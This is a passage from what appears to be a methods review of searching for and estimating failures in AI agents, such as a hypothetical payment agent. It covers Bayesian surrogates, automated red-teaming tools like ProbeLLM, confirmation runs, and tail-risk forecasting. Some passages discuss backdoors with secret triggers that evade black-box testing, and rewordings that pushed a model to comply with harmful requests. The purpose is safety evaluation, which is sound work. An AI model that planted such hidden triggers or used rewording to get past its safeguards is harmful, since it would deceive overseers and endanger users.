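In the traffic task, about 32% of the new method's runs were failures, compared with 21% to 23% for random choice. BAMS, which uses a Gaussian process, reached about 27%. Parashar and colleagues attribute its lower rate to the difficulty of scaling Gaussian processes.

The number of runs is unlikely to be the problem, since Kyger and colleagues used 150 for the diffuser. The 384 inputs are a better explanation. There were fewer than half as many runs as inputs, and with so many inputs most scenarios are about equally far apart, so the kernel is of little use for separating similar scenarios from different ones. The rule for choosing runs seems to have mattered at least as much as the surrogate, because another rival used the same neural network as the new method with a different rule and reached only about 24%.

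The four-legged robot test, with three inputs and 30 runs, is closer to the payment agent. The Gaussian process did nearly as well as the new method on this test. About 50% of its runs were failures, compared with 60% for the new method, a difference within the variation between searches. But the most severe failures made up about 20% of the new method's runs and none of the Gaussian process's. BAMS tended to test conditions close to the failure threshold, so it found many mild failures and missed the severe ones. With only two repeats, this could be chance, but a method that maps the failure threshold would also be expected to find fewer severe failures than one that looks for the lowest margin.

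The vehicle-detection task is another case where failure counts can mislead. When Parashar and colleagues removed both steps that spread the search out, the share of runs that failed rose from 24% to 32%, but their measure of how varied the failures were fell from 0.78 to 0.48.

Some of the systems are fairly old. The robot arm used RT-1-X, a control model from 2023, and the vehicle-detection images come from a dataset published in 2012. But having more inputs than runs is a problem for systems of any age, and it is another reason to describe the payment agent's messages with a few ratings instead of an embedding.

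A cheaper model or a batch of five bills could serve as a proxy in tests of the payment agent. Before relying on either proxy, the tester should run it and the full test under perhaps ten sets of conditions and check that both give bad results under the same ones.

### Searches led by language models

A language model can also run the search itself. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from ProEval's) has a language model write each new test question and uses a tree search to choose what to base it on. Each question in the tree leads to new ones. One branch of the search looks for new topics, and the other makes small changes to questions that have already caused failures.

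The program scores a question v, which follows from question u, by

E(v)/N(v) + β √(log N(u) / N(v)),

where N counts the tests that followed from a question and E counts how many of them failed. The first term favours questions that lead to failures, and the second favours questions with few follow-ups so far. With β = 1 and 12 tests under u, a question with six failures in ten tests scores 1.10, while one with a single failure in two tests scores 1.61. The program picks the second.

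This balances exploitation and exploration much as an acquisition rule does, but without a surrogate. A failure raises the scores only along its own path in the tree, whereas a Gaussian process can also lower its predictions for similar inputs that the search reached by a different path.

ProbeLLM tested 12 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on questions it generated starting from five benchmarks. The share of generated questions that a model got wrong ranged from 31% for GPT-oss-20b on one benchmark to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B on another. The comparison with two earlier automated methods, AutoDetect and PAIR, used only Llama 3.1 8B. That model got more of ProbeLLM's questions wrong on all five benchmarks (75% on one, for example, compared with 45% and 35% for the other methods). The main comparison did not include a Gaussian process, so it cannot show whether a surrogate would have found more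 failures.

The failures ProbeLLM found were also fairly varied. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a clustering program sorted the failures from existing benchmarks into four groups and those from ProbeLLM into ten. The average test in ProbeLLM's cost analysis cost less than $0.10. A search that learns slowly is affordable at that price, but not at the $92 that each run of the payment agent costs.

*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) most directly compares an agent with and without a surrogate. The agent, Sara, can query a Gaussian process for predictions, uncertainty estimates and suggested runs. It can accept a suggestion, change it or test something else. Most experiments used Claude Opus 4.8 and some used GPT 5.5, both from 2026, so the agents are much newer than those in the other studies.

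The tasks were to find the best value of a function, not failures in an AI system. The table shows the median gap, over ten searches, between each method's best result and the best possible one, so lower is better. The units differ between rows. For the language model searching alone, the tests used LLAMBO, an earlier method, with Opus 4.8.

| Task | Ordinary Bayesian optimisation | Language model alone | Sara with Opus 4.8 | Sara with GPT 5.5 |
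|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann function, 6 inputs, no description | 0.012 | 1.08 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Ackley function, 20 inputs, no description | 6.5 | 17.7 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| Simulated Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, described in words | 7.4 | 38.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Neural network settings (Airlines data), described in words | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Without a description of the reaction, Sara with Opus 4.8 did about as well as ordinary Bayesian optimisation, and the language model alone did far worse. With a description, Sara started in a sensible region and used the surrogate to improve from there. The language model alone also started well but stopped improving early. The team built the reactions as simulated functions that follow known chemistry, so the descriptions were bound to help. A misleading description might have slowed the search.

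Brunzema and colleagues also ran the same agent with the surrogate's predictions and suggestions hidden. On standard test functions, this version sometimes did surprisingly well because the language model recognised the function from its results, even though the team had renamed the inputs and moved the optimum. The surrogate gave a clear advantage on random functions with 12 and 16 inputs, which no model could have seen in training.

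A test of the payment agent partly resembles both situations. Its results do not follow a well-known function, but the tester can describe the test in words. An agent that had read the software's documentation might guess that a pause after 25 actions could fall in the middle of a batch, and suggest a run with that setting. A surrogate would be better at working out how the margin changes as tool errors and conversation length vary together.

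These results seem to conflict with those of Martin and colleagues, whose agent did worse when it could consult the surrogate freely, but the two agents had different tools. Theirs could only ask how uncertain the surrogates were about a particular input, while Sara could ask for complete suggestions and keep a record of past runs. The choice of model also matters, since the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.8 with the same tools on the ten-input Ackley function. A tester using a weaker agent could let the acquisition rule pick a fixed share of the runs, as Martin and colleagues did.

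### Overlap with the profile method

No study in this section estimates a worst-case curve over a numerical control setting. None uses triangulation to place candidates, so the evidence for tricands still comes from engineering and standard test functions.

| Study | Gaussian process guides the search | Worst case at each control setting | Looks for the lowest margin | Candidates in untested gaps |
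|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Partly: worst edit of each message | No: counts varied failures | No: fixed pool and word edits |
| Huang and colleagues, ProEval | Yes | No | No: counts failures | Partly: favours uncertain questions among likely failures |
| Martin and colleagues | Yes, in some of the steps | No | No: counts failures | No: fixed list of combinations |
| Parashar and colleagues | Only in rival methods | No | Partly: counts failures by severity | Partly: favours scenarios far from earlier runs |
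| Huang and colleagues, ProbeLLM | No | No | No: counts failures and groups them | Partly: one branch looks for new topics |
| Brunzema and colleagues | Yes, but the agent can overrule it | No | Yes, in effect: seeks the single best value of a function | No |

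## What a found failure and an empty search show

Suppose the tester has used up the budget and the estimated worst-case curve dips to −0.4 at c = 30. This dip only predicts a failure. Tricands fall between or beyond the tested conditions, so the lowest point on the curve is usually at conditions where the agent hasn't been tested. One new run nearby can change the prediction there a lot, as it did in the three-run example. The tester should save a few runs for the lowest predicted points, and report a failing scenario only if a run there fails.

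### The worst of many noisy results

An observed failure can mislead too, if results vary from run to run. Suppose each run costs $1.84 and tests the agent on one bill, which either goes to the right account or doesn't. The tester tries 40 sets of conditions ten times each, for $736. In fact, the agent fails 5% of the time under every set of conditions.

For any one set of conditions, the chance of two or more failures in ten runs is

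1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 8.6%.

The chance that at least one of the 40 sets fails two or more times is 1 − 0.914⁴⁰, or about 97%. On average, the worst set's observed failure rate is 24%, nearly five times the true rate. In 37% of such tests, some set fails at least three times. The usual 95% interval for three failures in ten runs is 7% to 65%, which excludes the true rate. That interval is valid only when the tester picked the conditions in advance, rather than because they looked bad.

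Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate the size of this error for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrites that score best. Choosing the worst conditions is the same problem with the sign reversed. Suppose the true margins under K sets of conditions have standard deviation s, and each measurement adds independent noise with standard deviation e. The lowest measured margin is then, on average, κ√(s² + e²) below the mean, where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal values. The true margin under those conditions is, on average, only s²/(s² + e²) of that distance below the mean.

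With 16 sets of conditions, κ is 1.77. If the true margins average 0.4, s is 0.2 and e is 0.3, the lowest measured margin will be about −0.24, which looks like a failure. The true margin under those conditions will average about 0.20, which is a pass.

In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the final score overstated accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the model chose its rewrites using 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. In a separate check with 16 questions, using the formula to shrink the winners' apparent advantage cut the average error from 5.0 points to 0.6. A surrogate with an accurate noise term makes a similar correction, but both depend on estimates of s and e, which are poor when data are scarce.

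### Confirmation runs

Fresh runs at the chosen conditions are a safer remedy, because the tester can leave out the results that led to the choice. Testing 40 more bills costs $74. If two of them fail, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.6% to 17%, and the conditions may be no worse than any others. If 12 fail, the interval is 17% to 47%, and the failure is real. With batches of 50 bills, five fresh runs cost $460 and would reduce the standard error from 0.14 to 0.06.

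Fresh runs remove the bias but not the noise. Hu and Tang found that with 64 unused questions, gains were no longer overstated on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

A tester who tries to confirm five suspicious conditions at once and reports the worst makes a smaller version of the same error. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deal with this by freezing the shortlist when the search ends. They then repeatedly split a separate set of test questions in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. A simpler option for five conditions is to give each a 99% interval, so that all five intervals hold at once with at least 95% confidence.

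The tester should also pool the fresh runs for each set of conditions into a single estimate. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared two ways of using 128 responses to decide whether a model's pass rate on a question crossed a threshold. A single estimate from all 128 gave more reproducible labels than requiring four blocks of 32 to agree.

Pooling runs is only safe if they are independent. Forty runs that use four messages ten times each give the tester less information than 40 runs that each use a different message. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that pooling repeated runs across coding problems misstated the uncertainty by a factor of about two, and recommends resampling whole problems when calculating the interval. For the payment agent, the tester would resample whole messages.

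A confirmed failure is worth simplifying. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes programs that cut parts out of a failing test while checking, over repeated runs, that it still fails. On a lift controller, a mobile robot and a robot arm controlled by an AI model, the shorter tests often failed more reliably than the originals. A tester could shorten a failing 200-message conversation in the same way, and might learn which part causes the failure.

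### When the search finds nothing

The probability that N random runs all miss a region that fills a share v of the space is (1 − v)ᴺ.

| Share of the space that fails | Missed by 60 runs | Missed by 150 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | practically 0 | 29 |
| 1% | 55% | 22% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 86% | 2,995 |

A region that fills 0.1% of the space can consist of ordinary conditions. With three nuisance conditions, it could be a block that spans a tenth of each range: 3 percentage points of tool errors, 20 messages and one point of urgency.

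Two versions of the payment agent could both fail in a block of this size, around 15% tool errors, 130 messages and an urgency of 6. In one version, each added difficulty makes the agent pay a few more bills twice, so its margin falls from 0.8 far from the block to 0.5 about halfway there and 0.2 just outside. Some of the evenly spread starting runs will land on this slope, the surrogate will predict lower margins closer to the block, and the search may reach it within a few more runs.

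The other version has a bug that erases the list of paid bills under exactly those conditions. Its margin is 0.8 everywhere outside the block and −0.6 inside. Until a run lands in the block, every result is 0.8, so the search follows the same path as it would without the block. If the block could be anywhere, each run on that path has a 0.1% chance of hitting it. The chance that at least one of 150 runs hits it is therefore at most 15%, compared with 14% for random runs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves the same bound for failing inputs scattered at random, however the tester chooses each run.

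Isolated failures are hard to find by search. The AutoODD search was slower when its planted failures were scattered, and the StableOpt lower bound relies on narrow valleys, which pose the same difficulty. Real agents probably have both isolated failures and broad ones that develop gradually. An empty search is good evidence against the broad failures but little evidence against the isolated ones.

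A small budget can also make a sloping surface look flat. *Optimal Recovery Meets Bayesian Learning* (Verbii, 2026) compared five acquisition rules on a ten-input function, with a budget of 23 runs. In five of six searches, all five rules chose the same runs. Verbii attributes this to every candidate being so far from the data that the surrogate's uncertainty was about the same for all of them.

A tester who finds no failures might want to claim that the agent rarely fails, that its worst-case curve is positive, or that it has no failures at all, but each claim needs different evidence.

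### "The agent rarely fails"

If N independent runs all pass, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p comes from

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05,

which gives roughly 3/N. For 150 runs the limit is 2.0%, and for 60 runs it is 4.9%. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same calculation to a simulated walking robot and finds that about 45 clean runs are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%.

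The calculation requires the tester to draw conditions at random from the mix that occurs in use, which an adaptive search does not do. In the search by Moss and colleagues, the system failed in 57% of runs, although its estimated failure rate in use was 0.58%. An adaptive search can also make the failure rate look too low. Suppose 10% of real sessions have a 3% tool error rate and between five and ten messages, and the agent always fails in them. A search whose model predicts failures in long, urgent conversations could make 150 runs without testing any such session. The tester would then report a failure rate below 2% when the true rate is at least 10%.

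When a search picks its runs at random with known probabilities, Moss and colleagues correct for this with a weight for each run, equal to how common its conditions are in use divided by how likely the search was to choose them. The weights don't help if every run passes, because the estimated failure rate and its estimated variance are then both zero, and the interval has no width. Most acquisition rules also pick the single highest-scoring candidate, so there is no selection probability to divide by. Separate random runs are simpler, but 20 runs without a failure only put an upper limit of 14% on the failure rate.

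Even random test runs can mislead if the mix of test conditions differs from real use. Srivastava considers two agents that behave identically except under rare trigger conditions, where only one fails. If the trigger makes up 0.1% of test conditions but 10% of real use, any estimate of the real-use failure rate based on 150 random test runs will be wrong by at least 2.2 percentage points on average for one of the two agents.

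The tester must also fix the stopping rule in advance. Showing a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 runs with no failures or 93 runs with one. If a tester plans 59 runs but extends the test to 93 when exactly one fails, an agent with a true failure rate of 5% would pass 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) raises two further problems for agents that people supervise. If a reviewer catches and rejects the agent's mistakes, a clean record is evidence about the reviewer, not the agent. This applies to the payment agent at low confirmation limits, where a person checks its work often. Small risks also accumulate, so an agent that fails in 0.5% of actions has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 actions.

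How risk accumulates over repeated attempts depends on whether a setback erases the agent's progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies dangerous tasks that an agent can complete only by passing several milestones in order. In one example, the agent failed all ten test attempts at each of four milestones. If every setback in deployment would send the agent back to the start, these 40 failures show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If the agent would keep its progress, the same 1% limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than it was in the test.

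### "The worst-case curve is positive"

This claim is about the harshest conditions in range, however rare, and it relies on the surrogate's intervals, which were much too narrow in some of the profile experiments. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that this problem can arise even with a well-chosen surrogate. The test used 100 random functions, with 10,000 sets of noisy results for each, and gave the Gaussian process the correct kernel and length scale. On average, the true function still went outside a band of two standard deviations either side of the mean in about 27% of the data sets. Even a band that covers the function at most points will sometimes miss it at a few, and for a worst-case curve, one miss at the lowest point is enough to make a failure look like a pass.

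Some wider bands come with a mathematical guarantee, but they need an upper limit on the function's complexity, like the constant B in the StableOpt theorem. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that a wrong limit led to significant safety violations in experiments, and concludes that methods that depend on such a limit cannot currently ensure safety in practice.

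The tester can also measure how wrong the intervals are. *Gaussian process interpolation with conformal prediction* (2024) and *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* (2024) both warn that a misspecified model can make Gaussian process intervals unreliable. They use conformal prediction, which corrects the intervals using results not used to fit the model. In a simple version, the tester sets aside 19 random runs, fits the surrogate to the rest, and divides each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation, s. If the largest ratio is 3.1, the interval becomes μ ± 3.1s instead of μ ± 1.96s. The result of one more random run then has at least a 19/20, or 95%, chance of falling inside its interval, whatever the kernel.

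This guarantee applies to new conditions drawn in the same way as the 19, but the lowest point on a worst-case curve is not a random draw. In Verbii's tests on five data sets, conformal intervals meant to cover 95% of results covered about 89% when the new inputs came from a different part of the input range, and 78% on the worst data set. A large ratio is a good reason to distrust a positive curve, but a small ratio does not prove the curve right.

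### "No failure exists"

Black-box runs alone cannot establish this claim, because they show only what the agent does under the tested conditions. An agent that fails in a small enough region between the tested points would produce the same results. Someone could even plant such a failure deliberately. Srivastava proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a person with a secret key could trigger unsafe behaviour that any practical black-box test has at most a negligible chance of detecting.

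With an added assumption, an empty search can show that the agent passes everywhere. Suppose the tester knows that moving any or all of the inputs by up to a tenth of their ranges changes the margin by at most 0.3, and that this limit grows in proportion to the distance. Running every combination of the four inputs at one sixth, one half and five sixths of their ranges takes 81 runs. Every possible combination is within a sixth of the range of one of these runs on every input, so its margin differs from that run's by at most 0.5. If all 81 runs return margins above 0.5, and repeating a run gives the same result, the agent passes everywhere. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* builds its safer algorithms on a limit of this kind, because engineers can often judge how fast a physical quantity changes. It's hard to see how anyone could justify such a limit for a language model, and the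 agent with the erased list would violate it.

Knowledge of the system's design can provide stronger evidence than an empty search. If the payment software refuses every transfer to an account not on the supplier list, the agent cannot send money to a stranger's account. A few tests of that rule would be more convincing than thousands of runs of the agent.

### Checks before trusting an empty search

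The tester can check some of the model's assumptions without running the agent again, by refitting the same results with a rougher kernel, or with the length scale halved and doubled, and redrawing the worst-case curve each time. If the curve becomes negative under one plausible choice, the next run should test the conditions where the fits disagree most. Agreement between the fits is weaker evidence, because they all use the same data and an isolated failure that the runs missed would not appear in any of them.

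A tester can check the search itself by planting a failure. This means treating the fitted surrogate's mean as if it were the agent, subtracting a dip at a random place, and running the whole search on this artificial function. With an ordinary Gaussian process, at about six seconds per added run, 30 searches of 40 added runs each take about two hours. If the search finds a wide, gradual dip in 27 of 30 attempts but a narrow, abrupt one in only three, an empty search is much stronger evidence against wide, gradual failures than against narrow, abrupt ones. The artificial function is probably smoother than the real agent, so these success rates are likely to be optimistic. It is also worth making one real run in which the test software deliberately misdirects a payment, to check that the grader reports it.

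The same 19 held-out random runs can test the intervals and give a rough limit on the average failure rate. The tester should draw them from realistic conditions and keep their results out of the search until it ends.

Finally, some of the budget should go to regions that the surrogate predicts are safe. If ten random runs from such a region all pass, up to 26% of it could still fail (at 95% confidence). These runs would reveal a surrogate that is badly wrong over a wide area, but probably not one that has missed a small pocket of failures.

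### Forecasting rare failures

Another line of work estimates how bad the worst case will be without searching for it. A message that produces no harmful reply in a few tries may still produce one in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability, p, that each message in a random sample produces a harmful reply, and look at how the highest values of p grow with the size of the sample.

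Their forecast uses the score ψ = −log(−log p). Among the riskiest messages, the share with a score above ψ should follow a straight line on a log scale:

log(share above ψ) = aψ + b.

The program fits a and b to the ten highest scores and extends the line. Suppose the riskiest message in ten has p = 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest in 100 has p = 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, and under the formula it is multiplied by 3/4 again with each further tenfold increase in the number of messages. The riskiest message in 1,000 should then have p = 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6%, and the riskiest in 10,000 about 2%.

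Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using four Claude models from 2024 or earlier. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a program can calculate without generating any replies. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 messages to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 messages. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler forecast, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

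In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of replies needed to estimate the probability of a harmful one. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful replies become common, sample from the altered model, and weight each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the altered one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and the method could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. It requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single replies from fairly small models.

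Their results also show how rough the surface can be. They had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would comply rose from about one in a million to 19%. The 19% is the highest of 25 estimates, so selection may have inflated it, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies sooner.

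A surrogate that makes similar predictions for messages with similar meanings would predict such jumps badly. A forecast can still work despite them because it doesn't compare messages with each other. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. However, the random split put rewordings of the same request in both sets, which probably made the test easier.

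| | Surrogate-guided search | Tail forecast |
|---|---|---|
| How the tester picks conditions | Adaptively, anywhere in range | At random, from the mix expected in use |
| What each test must measure | A margin | A probability of failure, even a tiny one |
| Main assumption | Similar conditions give similar results | The highest probabilities keep growing along the same line |
| Result | Which conditions fail, and an estimate of W(c) | How risky the worst of n future sessions will be |

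Jones and colleagues note that optimising for failures can find cases too rare to ever come up, and can miss failures by searching the wrong inputs or stopping at a local optimum. A forecast avoids these errors, but it does not show an engineer what to fix, and it becomes unreliable if real users behave differently from the sample. Neither approach can predict the case of the agent with the erased list, because the ten riskiest conditions in a sample that missed the block contain no evidence of that block.

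For the payment agent, cost is the main obstacle. Measuring failure probabilities of around 1 in 1,000 under 100 sets of conditions would take at least 100,000 bills, or $184,000. Even 500 bills per set would cost $92,000, compared with about $5,500 for the 60-run search. If the model's provider reveals the probability of each token, the tester could instead stop the agent just before a payment and read off the probability that it enters a particular wrong account number. That would cost far less, but it would miss every failure that begins earlier in the session.
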